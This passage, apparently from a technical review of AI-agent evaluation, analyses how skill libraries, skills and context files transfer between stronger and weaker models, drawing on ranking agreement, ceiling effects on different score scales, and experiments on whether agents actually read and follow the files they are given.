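| QwQ's reasoning or gpt-oss's | Nemotron 1.5B: +8 (z = 1.24) | OpenThinker 7B: −7 (z = −1.01) | 1.02 |

The first two pass, the third just misses, and the fourth falls well short. Pairing the results by task would probably raise all of these z-scores. But these comparisons stood out because their differences were large, and choosing the most striking of many comparisons makes a false reversal more likely.

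If the test doesn't detect a reversal, that is only weak evidence that the two receivers agree. With a standard error of 5 points, A and B would have to differ by more than 14 points for each receiver, in opposite directions, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) uses a simpler rule for comparing a single skill with no skill. It takes the skill's gains on ten tasks and computes the average gain for every possible way of flipping their signs. It counts the skill as helpful or harmful only if fewer than 5% of these averages are at least as far from zero as the actual average.

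### Agreement across a whole ranking

With more than two artefacts, *Kendall's tau* summarises how far two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of artefacts that both receivers put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. It weights all pairs equally, so reversing the order of two nearly equal artefacts counts as much as reversing the order of the best and the worst.

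*Selection loss* is the score a receiver gets with its own best artefact minus the score it gets with the artefact that ranked best for another receiver. It can be tiny even when tau is near zero, if the artefacts are almost equally good.

Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide enough data in *SkillMentor* to calculate both. They trained a small model, the mentor, to find the recurring mistakes of another model, the receiver, and write skills that correct them. The mentor invents test tasks, which both the receiver and a stronger reference model attempt. It then writes candidate skills for the task on which the receiver falls furthest behind, and a skill enters the library only if the receiver does much better with it on a second try. One skill, for a payment app, is to look for a request among the pending ones instead of among past transactions.

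Bao and colleagues built a library for each of eight models and then gave every library to every model. They did this on two benchmarks, AppWorld, which has tasks in simulated phone apps, and BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions. These are the percentages for the strongest and the weakest receiver, Qwen3.5 9B and 0.6B:

| Library built for | AppWorld, 9B | AppWorld, 0.6B | BFCLv3, 9B | BFCLv3, 0.6B |
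|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 30.0 | 13.6 | 47.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.0 | 17.1 | 68.2 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 40.3 | 14.9 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 41.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5 0.6B | 41.3 | 24.3 | 67.9 | 41.0 |
| MiMo 7B | 41.6 | 21.3 | 67.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 41.1 | 22.5 | 69.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 40.6 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 26.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.8 | 17.1 | 67.4 | 30.4 |

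A mentor trained from Qwen3.5 4B wrote all the libraries. The left column shows the model whose mistakes each library corrects, not the model that wrote it. The experiment is therefore about libraries built around weak and strong models.

Eight libraries make 28 pairs. On AppWorld, the two receivers' rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 6, with one tie, so tau is 15/28, or about 0.54. On BFCLv3, they agree on 11 and disagree on 16, with one tie, so tau is about −0.18. Neither value is clearly different from zero, because tau for two unrelated rankings of eight items varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.29. The apparent moderate agreement on AppWorld and slight reversal on BFCLv3 could therefore both be noise.

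The 9B model's scores also barely differ between libraries. They span 1.3 points on AppWorld and 2.0 on BFCLv3, compared with 9.4 and 14.5 for the 0.6B model. For the 9B model with its own library, Bao and colleagues report a spread of 0.8 points on AppWorld and 1.2 on BFCLv3, without explaining what it measures. If it is a standard error, the largest difference between any two libraries is about 1.2 standard errors on either benchmark, so no pair could pass Gail and Simon's test. If it is the standard deviation across, say, three runs, and the published score is their average, eight equally useful libraries would typically span as many points as these do on both benchmarks.

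Selection loss depends heavily on which model is used to choose the library. On AppWorld, the 0.6B model does best with its own library, which leaves the 9B model 0.3 points below its best score. The 9B model does best with MiMo's library, which leaves the 0.6B model 3.0 points below its best score.

On BFCLv3, the strong receiver, the 9B model, scores 1.3 points lower with the library that works best for the weak receiver, the 0.6B model, than with its own best. Gemma's and DeepSeek's libraries tie for first place with the 9B model, so its scores give no basis for choosing between them. But the 0.6B model scores 1.9 points below its best with Gemma's library and 14.5 points below with DeepSeek's.

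Small selection losses can come from noise alone, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Under the three-run assumption, the apparent loss among eight libraries would average 0.7 points on AppWorld and 1.0 on BFCLv3 even if they were equally useful.

Zhang and Long's data clearly show this bias. For each agent and task, they chose whichever condition had scored higher, with the skill or without it. Compared with always loading the skill, this seemed to gain 5.5 points when they scored it on the same runs, but it lost 1.65 points on runs they had set aside. To estimate selection loss fairly, researchers have to choose the artefact on one set of runs and score it on another.

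### Do libraries built around weak models transfer upward?

Bao and colleagues conclude that libraries built around weaker models work well for stronger ones, but that libraries built around stronger models are of limited use to weaker ones. They reason that a strong model makes fewer mistakes while the mentor builds a library around it, so the library leaves out procedures that a weaker model needs.

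The 9B model's results are consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that it does about equally well with any of the libraries. It still fails most AppWorld tasks, though it may already solve nearly all the ones these libraries could help with. Its scores are not enough to decide between the two explanations, because the other seven libraries all come from weaker models.

Scores for the receivers in the middle can distinguish between libraries. Qwen3.5 4B scores 24.4% on AppWorld with no library and 35.1% with its own. It scores 31.0% and 31.3% with libraries from the two models that are stronger than it on that benchmark, and between 34.8% and 35.6% with libraries from the five weaker models. The division falls between the stronger models' libraries and the rest, as Bao and colleagues' claim implies.

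The rest of the matrix shows the same pattern. Ranking the models by their scores without a library gives 28 upward transfers (from a weaker model to a stronger one) and 28 downward transfers on each benchmark. Every upward transfer came within 0.7 points of the receiver's score with its own library on AppWorld, and within 1.0 on BFCLv3. Every downward transfer fell short of that score, by 0.7 to 9.4 points on AppWorld and 1.0 to 15.0 on BFCLv3. The simpler explanation fits the 9B model but not the others. Every receiver also scored higher with each library than with none, so the matrix has no sign changes.

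The proposed reason for the pattern is less convincing, because the results differ too sharply between models of nearly equal strength. On BFCLv3, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Qwen3.5 2B score 35.5% and 35.0% without a library, so they should make about the same number of mistakes and end up with similarly complete libraries. Yet the 2B model does 6.8 points worse with DeepSeek's library than with its own, while DeepSeek does slightly better with the 2B model's library than with its own. On AppWorld, where the 2B model is the stronger of the two, the direction flips, and DeepSeek does 8.6 points worse with the 2B model's library than with its own.

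The shortfall also does not grow steadily with the capability gap. On AppWorld, DeepSeek scores 27.3% with the 9B model's library and 22.0% with the 4B model's, although the 9B model is further above DeepSeek.

The upward transfers are also puzzling, because they vary so little. If the reported spreads were standard errors of independent scores, more than half of the upward transfers on AppWorld should have differed from the receiver's own-library score by more than 0.7 points, and none did. Some of the noise may cancel because all the scores come from the same tasks, but checking that would require per-task results.

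The matrix does contain at least one well-supported reversal, between two receivers that are closer in capability. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5 4B does 3.8 points better with its own library than with the 9B model's, while DeepSeek, the weaker receiver, does 5.3 points worse with the 4B model's library than with the 9B model's. Even if the reported spreads are treated as standard errors, the z-scores are 3.0 and −3.7, well past the cutoff. However, this reversal was chosen after the fact from 784 combinations of two libraries and two receivers. It may also owe more to tailoring than to any difference in capability, because the 4B model's library was built for that model.

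## How do ceilings change a ranking?

Qwen3.5 9B may have scored about the same with all eight of Bao and colleagues' skill libraries because it had little left to gain from any of them. That would be a *ceiling effect*, which makes good and mediocre artefacts look alike. Ceilings can also change how artefacts rank, even when every receiver uses them equally well.

### A model of the gain

Exam designers often use the Rasch model, which gives the chance of solving a task as

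P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A receiver whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Ability and difficulty are both measured in *logits*. A success rate p corresponds to ln(p / (1 − p)) logits, so 50% is 0 logits, 95% is 2.94 and 5% is −2.94.

Suppose an artefact adds 1 logit to the ability of every receiver that gets it. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the gains are:

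| Score without the artefact | Score with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 5.0% | +3.1 |
| 5.0% | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| 50.0% | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 95.0% | 98.1% | +3.1 |

The small gain in the first row is a *floor effect*. The tasks are so far beyond the weakest receiver that an extra logit rarely makes it succeed. An extra logit raises the success rate by at most 24.5 points, for a receiver that goes from 38% to 62%.

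Earlier research on coding agents also assumes a fixed addition. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent's ability as its language model's ability plus a fixed contribution from its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used a similar formula to predict the scores of model-scaffold pairs left out of the data. On 500 software-repair tasks, the predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for a rule that adds percentages instead of logits. On 89 command-line tasks, the errors were 4.1 and 12.1 points.

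This is weaker support than it seems, because averaging the same model's scores in other scaffolds predicted results almost as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. Bulut also found that scaffolds do not add exactly the same amount to every model. This variation is small compared with the differences between models, but not compared with the differences between scaffolds. Among the command-line runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, scaffolds accounted for 5% of the variation in ability and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 4%, though the 4% includes some noise. On the software-repair tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result (53%) with a scaffold from the company EPAM, while GPT-4o got one of its worst (26%) with the same scaffold.

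A fixed addition can predict scores fairly well and still get the order of scaffolds wrong. It is useful here as a baseline because it shows which reversals can occur when all receivers use an artefact equally well.

### When artefacts help on different tasks

If artefact A adds more than artefact B on every task, A gives every receiver a higher expected score, whatever the mix of difficulties. Suppose A adds 2 logits everywhere and B adds 1.5. A receiver that scores 50% unaided reaches 88.1% with A and 81.8% with B, a gap of 6.3 points. A receiver that scores 98.2% unaided reaches 99.8% with A and 99.6% with B. A still leads, but by only about 0.16 points, or one task in 600. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the strong receiver's measured ranking of A and B would be little better than chance.

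The order itself can change if the artefacts help on different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with a difference of 4 logits between them. A adds 2 logits on easy tasks and nothing on hard ones, while B adds 1.5 on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones. The weak receiver starts at 0 logits on easy tasks and −4 on hard ones, and the strong receiver starts at 4 and 0. Their average scores are:

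| Artefact | Weak receiver | Strong receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| A | 44.9% (+19.0) | 74.9% (+0.8) |
| B | 28.8% (+2.9) | 90.0% (+15.9) |

The weak receiver fails most of the hard tasks with or without B. The strong receiver already solves 98% of the easy tasks, so A can barely improve its score on them. Neither receiver misreads or ignores the artefacts, and each artefact adds the same number of logits for both. The reversal still matters to a user, because B is by far the better choice for the strong receiver and A for the weak one.

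The reversal also doesn't depend on an even split between easy and hard tasks. The weak receiver does better with A whenever more than 13% of the tasks are easy, and the strong receiver only when more than 95% are, so any benchmark between those limits would produce a reversal. However, both receivers do better with A on easy tasks and with B on hard ones. Separate scores for easy and hard tasks would show this, but an overall average hides it.

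The same problem arises in education research. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024) show in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that summary scores alone cannot distinguish a treatment that helps some people more than others from one that helps more on some questions than on others. In a randomised trial of a reading programme for second-graders, the benefit seemed to depend on the pupils' earlier scores. Using the answers to individual questions, Gilbert and colleagues traced this to a link between how easy a question was and how much the programme helped with it.

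According to *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), a drug's benefit in a trial can also falsely appear to depend on how ill patients were at the start if the drug affects common symptoms differently from rare ones.

### Conclusions that depend on the scale

In the first example, 1 extra logit was worth 23.1 points to the receiver at 50% and 3.1 points to the one at 95%. Measured in points, the weaker receiver gained far more. Measured in logits, they gained the same. A third measure, *normalised gain*, divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

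g = (score with − score without) / (100% − score without)

*Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide for physics teachers, describes g as the measure physics teachers most commonly use. Here g is 46% for the weaker receiver and 62% for the stronger one, so the stronger receiver now has the larger gain.

Normalised gain (g) adjusts for ceilings, but it can overcorrect. Under the logistic model, adding 1 logit gives a g close to zero for a receiver at the floor, and g rises towards 63% as the receiver gets stronger. The bias is less predictable in real classrooms. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) notes that earlier studies found it in opposite directions. Normalised gain also can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. For example, a receiver that drops from 95% to 85% has a normalised gain of −200%.

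In Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet result, which model gained more with Anthropic's file depends on the measure. gpt-4.1-mini gained more than the much stronger gpt-5.4 in points (10.0 against 8.5) and in logits (0.62 against 0.37), but its normalised gain was smaller (12% against 21%).

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which conclusions are safe from this problem. He imagines a memory experiment in which the rate of correct answers falls faster over time in one condition than in another. That rate is only an indirect measure of how much information is left in memory. If all we know is that more information means more correct answers, the information may have faded faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or more slowly.

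No increasing rescaling can remove a *crossover*, where the order of the conditions changes. Ranking reversals and sign changes are crossovers. The finding that weak receivers gain more usually isn't one, so it may disappear when the scale changes.

With at least three receivers and three artefacts, some patterns are safe even without a crossover. One of Loftus's invented examples works if we treat the rows as receivers and the columns as artefacts:

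| Receiver | Artefact 1 | Artefact 2 | Artefact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Weak | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The artefacts rank in the same order for all three receivers, but no rescaling can turn these scores into a receiver's ability plus a fixed addition for each artefact. The strong receiver with artefact 2 beats the middle one with artefact 3, so its advantage over the middle receiver must exceed what artefact 3 adds beyond artefact 2. The middle receiver with artefact 1 beats the weak one with artefact 2, so its advantage over the weak receiver must exceed what artefact 2 adds beyond artefact 1. Together, these imply that the strong receiver with artefact 1 should beat the weak one with artefact 3, but it scores 50% and the weak one scores 55%.

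Applying an increasing function to a single receiver's average score does not change the order of the artefacts, but rescaling each task's score before averaging can. In the example with easy and hard tasks, A adds an average of 1 logit per task and B adds 0.75, so an average of logits puts A first even for the strong receiver, which solves far more tasks with B. Averaging the percentages is the right choice for anyone who cares about the number of tasks solved.

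### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Zhang and Long reanalysed, has gains for enough receivers to show how much the scale matters in practice. It tests agents on 87 tasks in eight areas, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. All but six would take a human specialist at least an hour. An agent works in a fresh copy of the task's environment, with either the instructions alone or the instructions and a folder of expert-written skills, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. The skills have to apply to a whole class of problems and may not contain the answer to the task. The instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to find the relevant ones itself.

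The current results cover 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold. Every configuration attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. The average score was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, and their normalised gains averaged 25.5%.

These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and used skills they had rated in the top quarter for quality.

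The following table adds the gain in logits, calculated from the average scores, for seven of the configurations:

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Skills | Points | Normalised | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% | 0.81 |
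| Grok 4.3, OpenHands | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 24.4% | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% | 0.28 |

The models' order changes depending on whether gains are measured in points, in logits or as normalised gain. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 gained less than MiniMax M2.7 in points and logits, but its normalised gain was much higher. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained more than Grok 4.3 in points but less in logits. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has the same rank on all three measures, and it is last.

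Across all 18 configurations, the correlation between the score without skills and the gain is −0.02 when the gain is measured in points, −0.20 in logits and +0.31 as normalised gain. With so few configurations, none of these is clearly different from zero, so the results don't show whether weak receivers gain more or less from skills than strong ones.

Ceilings and floors also explain little of the spread in gains. The average gain was 0.71 logits. If every configuration had gained that much and all tasks were equally difficult, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would have improved by 12.0 points instead of 4.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, which scored 45.7% without skills, by 17.5 points instead of 8.4. But the tasks differ widely. On one, the average success rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, or by 6.8 logits, so a fixed gain in logits does not describe individual tasks.

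Scores can hit a ceiling on some tasks even when the average is well below 100%. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the page for the current release, lists the goal of designing tasks on which the best systems score below 50%. But nearly every configuration solves some of the tasks and nearly all of them fail others, and this kind of mix of difficulties can change the ranking of artefacts.

The testing company Vals AI has run the benchmark on newer models. Its leaderboard, *SkillsBench* (2026, updated 19 November), concludes that skills "lifted strong and weak models alike". Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 44.9% to 65.9%, and Grok 4.3 from 19.3% to 40.6%. These gains are nearly equal in points, but Gemini, the stronger model, had the larger normalised gain (38% against 26%), while Grok had the larger gain in logits (1.05 against 0.86).

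Differences between sets of runs can matter as much as the choice of scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands gained 21.2 points in Vals AI's runs and 13.6 points in Li and colleagues' runs.

Each SkillsBench task comes with its own skills, so these results don't rank competing skills for the same task. Li and colleagues compare skills of different lengths, but across different tasks. Scores rose by 19.0 points on the 22 tasks with the shortest skills and by 21.5 on the 22 with the next shortest. The second group had a much lower unaided score, 19.8% against 37.6%, so its normalised gain was smaller, about 27% against 30%. Rescaling can change the order here because the two groups had different unaided scores.

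### Losses

An artefact that adds ability on some tasks and reduces it on none cannot lower a receiver's expected score. Near the ceiling its gain approaches zero, and a measured gain may be slightly negative by chance, but a loss that persists over many runs needs another explanation. Ceilings also hide harm. An artefact that subtracts 1 logit lowers a receiver's score by about 23 points if it starts at 50%, but by only 3 points if it starts at 98.1%.

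Ceilings can, however, determine which receiver loses from an artefact that does harm on some tasks. Suppose an artefact adds 1 logit on the hard tasks from before but subtracts 1 on the easy ones. The strong receiver gains 10.1 points on average, and the weak receiver loses 10.1, even though the artefact changes both receivers' abilities in the same way. The strong receiver is so close to the ceiling on easy tasks that the harm there lowers its score only slightly, and the weak receiver is so close to the floor on hard tasks that the help there raises its score only slightly. So when an artefact raises one receiver's average score and lowers another's, this does not show that only one of them followed bad advice, but it does show that the artefact made at least one of them worse at some of the tasks.

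In Yu and colleagues' household experiment, the detailed skills clearly harmed Qwen3 8B on simple fetching tasks. The losses on SkillsBench are much less certain. Skills lowered the average score on 16 of 84 tasks in the benchmark's first version and on 13 of 87 in the current one. This small drop is not evidence that skills have become safer, because the tasks also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the current set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments.

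The largest loss on any current task is 7.4 points. Since 18 configurations attempted each task three times, that is a difference of four successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues found larger losses when agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. The three configurations tested this way had scored between 36.0% and 46.8% without skills, and their scores fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A ceiling can't explain these losses, and bad advice may not fully explain them either. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from two of the configurations, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 10 of those runs, the agents never opened or mentioned the skills, so the content of the skills did not cause whatever went wrong.

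## When do receivers ignore what they are given?

The agents that never opened their own skills on SkillsBench gave no information about whether those skills were any good. The same doubt hangs over any artefact whose gain is close to zero, because four different things can produce that result:

- The receiver never opened the artefact.
- It read the artefact and rejected it, or just failed to act on it.
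- It did what the artefact recommends, but would have done so anyway.
- It changed how it worked, but solved no more tasks.

The log of a run, or *trace*, shows whether the receiver opened the file. If it did, an experimenter can measure *adherence*, the share of the artefact's instructions that the receiver's work follows, with and without the artefact. If adherence is low in both conditions, the receiver did not act on the advice. If it is high in both, the advice was redundant. If it rises with the artefact but the success rate does not change, the artefact changed the work but not the result. The experimenter can also replace the file's content but keep its name, to test whether the content matters.

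### Unopened files

An agent normally sees only a skill's name and a short description, and opens the full file if these seem relevant. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) defines the *invocation rate* as the share of identical repeated runs in which the agent opens the relevant skill. When a job needs several skills, even a moderate rate means the agent will often miss at least one. If a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with an independent probability of 0.6, it opens all four only 13% of the time.

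On SkillsBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a task's skills in 99% of runs, while Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 did so in 58%. Kimi still gained 20.6 points from having skills available. If unopened skills made no difference, its average gain in the runs where it opened one was about 36 points. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck.

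Receivers can also use an output in one run and ignore it in the next. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports that agents read a workflow skill in every repetition for only 28–47% of investment-banking and law tasks, compared with 62–88% of management-consulting tasks. In one trace from *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), the model GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, loaded only one, and failed.

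An agent may open a file and still fail to follow its guidance correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills. That figure combines misuse with non-use, which have different remedies.

### Measuring adherence and success separately

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, scored adherence and success separately. They collected about 500 published skills and had AI agents write about 1,000 tasks based on them. Each task has two hidden 100-point marking schemes. One covers *goal completion*, whether the agent produced what the user asked for. The other covers *instruction following*, whether it did so the way the skill prescribes. For example, one skill teaches a new command for the Hugging Face model library, and the instruction-following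 scheme deducts points for any use of the old one.

They tested 19 combinations of model and agent software with and without the skills. In the runs with skills, they told the agent that the relevant skills were installed, so small gains are less likely to be due to the agent not opening the files. The table shows eight of the models. The fifth column is the normalised gain in instruction following.

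| Model | Instructions, no skill | Instructions, skill | Gain | Normalised gain | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 28.2 | 70% | 93.3 → 97.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 75.3 | 31.7 | 56% | 85.3 → 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 23.4 | 54% | 92.0 → 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.8 | 70.4 | 29.6 | 50% | 85.3 → 93.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.0 | 77.5 | 29.5 | 57% | 88.3 → 95.6 |
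| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 11.4 | 22% | 89.3 → 92.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 30.4 | 46.8 | 16.4 | 24% | 66.0 → 66.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 18.6 | 25.2 | 6.6 | 8% | 45.7 → 50.0 |

Shaposhnikov and colleagues also averaged the two scores, and on this overall score smaller models tended to gain more than larger ones from the same family. GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points to GPT-5.4's 13.9, and Haiku gained 19.7 to Opus 4.8's 16.2. But the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 gained the most in the Claude family (22.1), and the larger models gained more in the DeepSeek and Nemotron families.

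Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 already followed more of the skill before seeing it, so they had less to gain, and they picked up a larger share of what was missing. Their smaller gains therefore don't mean that they ignored more of the skill. That share, the normalised gain, tends to favour strong receivers, but the scores don't show strong receivers consistently ignoring more when converted to logits either. On that scale, Opus 4.8 gained more than Haiku (1.60 against 1.37), and GPT-5.4 gained slightly less than nano (1.12 against 1.24).

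Kimi K2.6 is a more likely case of a model ignoring its skills. It gained only 7.1 points overall, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more than twice as much, even though both ran in the same agent software (Claude Code) and followed about as many of the instructions without skills. Shaposhnikov and colleagues infer that Kimi relied on its default behavior instead of the text. This can't be a fixed trait of the model, because Kimi gained a lot on SkillsBench, where it ran in different software and tests checked only the result.

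Nvidia's two Nemotron models gained 8.2 and 5.5 points overall. The larger one followed noticeably more instructions with the skill, but its goal completion did not change, so a study that measured only success would have recorded no gain for it.

These gains are larger than a fair test of usefulness would give, because the marking schemes reward choices that an agent often can't guess without the skill. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the runs with skills. They also work at Tessl, whose registry supplied the skills, and their only judge was Sonnet 4.6, the model with the largest gain.

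### Context files that change the work but not the result

Many software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md, with an overview of the code and instructions for AI agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help four coding agents. The agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written their own context files.

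Files generated by the agents' own models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). Agents did succeed more often with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. Having a stronger model write the file did not reliably help the two weaker agents, whose success rate rose by 2% on one set of tasks and fell by 3% on the other.

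Yet the agents clearly read the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are set up for it, which may explain part of the difference. But adding a file to the same tasks also led agents to run more tests, search more and use more project-specific tools. Generated files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets.

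The overviews of the code were less useful. They did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took extra steps to find and reread the context file, which was already in its input.

A smaller experiment, in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), reached the same conclusion about success. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times in each of three conditions: with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. In that order, Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6%, and Codex 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. This is weak confirmation, because the experiment would have missed a true effect of 30 points almost half the time. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

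Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. Facts about the project would not have fixed two of them. In one, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but wired up the check incorrectly. In the other, it built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug.

One project's context file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. Its running time fell by about a quarter with the file. This evidence comes from only a few tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but it suggests that following a context file can reduce an agent's work as well as add to it, depending on what the file tells the agent to do.

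### Swapping the content under the same name

Traces and adherence scores can mislead if the receiver would have behaved the same way with a different text. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* by changing the skill. They gave twelve models 300 true-or-false logic problems about made-up creatures, along with a skill called Forward Chaining, a procedure for applying the given rules in one direction only. In one variant they kept the procedure but renamed it Contradiction Checking, and in another they kept the name Forward Chaining but replaced the procedure with the one for contradiction checking. The skill was always in the prompt, so no model could fail to open it.

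The table gives each model's accuracy without a skill and the change, in percentage points, with each variant. "R1" models are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | New name, same content | Same name, new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29% | +52 | +50 | −1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | +49 | +43 | +7 |
| R1 7B | 47% | −1 | −3 | +1 |
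| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | −5 | +2 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | +17 | +16 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 58% | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| R1 14B | 68% | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| R1 32B | 71% | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 86% | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Three models gained a lot, and their gains depended on the procedure. Changing its name made little difference, but changing its content removed nearly all of the benefit. (Without a skill, the two GPT-5.4 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They may have followed false trails that the problems contain, which lead to the wrong answer, but the results don't establish this.)

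For the other nine, the near-zero gains have different causes. GPT-5 mini had no room to improve, but it still read skills. Its accuracy fell by 19 points when Hu and colleagues corrupted the procedure to allow rules to run backwards. A receiver may therefore follow bad advice even when it doesn't need help.

GPT-4.1 nano's results are harder to interpret. The original skill changed 38% of its answers, and the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. Hu and colleagues treat any changed answer as evidence that the model relied on the skill. But an irrelevant skill changed 37% of its answers, so most of these changes probably occurred because the model has low confidence in its answers and reacts to any extra text. For GPT-5.4 mini, the original skill changed 56% of answers and the irrelevant one changed only 10%.

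Asking a model whether it used a skill is no substitute for such a test. On 200 easier problems, eight of the models got every answer right with or without the skill, yet still listed it among the skills they had used. On the harder problems, Hu and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the skill had affected the answer. It was right in 31% of the cases it flagged, no better than random flagging, because 34% of all answers changed when the skill was removed. Some of those changes were probably arbitrary, though, and no reader could have detected them from a single trace.

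Receiving text can help an agent even when the content of the text doesn't matter. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reuse records of past tasks, either as full step-by-step logs or as short lessons drawn from them. One agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash to operate websites, received only short lessons. Its success rate fell when the researchers removed the lessons, but barely changed when they replaced the lessons with unrelated advice or strings of meaningless symbols. So the lessons helped compared with having none, but the agent's success rate could not have been used to rank good lessons above bad ones.

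By contrast, replacing full logs with logs from unrelated tasks clearly lowered performance in most settings. The exceptions were mainly knowledge questions, which the models could often answer from what they had learned in training.

### Do stronger models ignore more?

People often explain the smaller gains of strong models by assuming that these models rely on their own knowledge and make less use of what they are given. Testing this requires tasks that even a strong model can't solve from its own knowledge.

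CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has 1,899 such tasks. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing new or obscure material, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone network. Without the contexts, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, from 13.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 23.7% for GPT-5.1.

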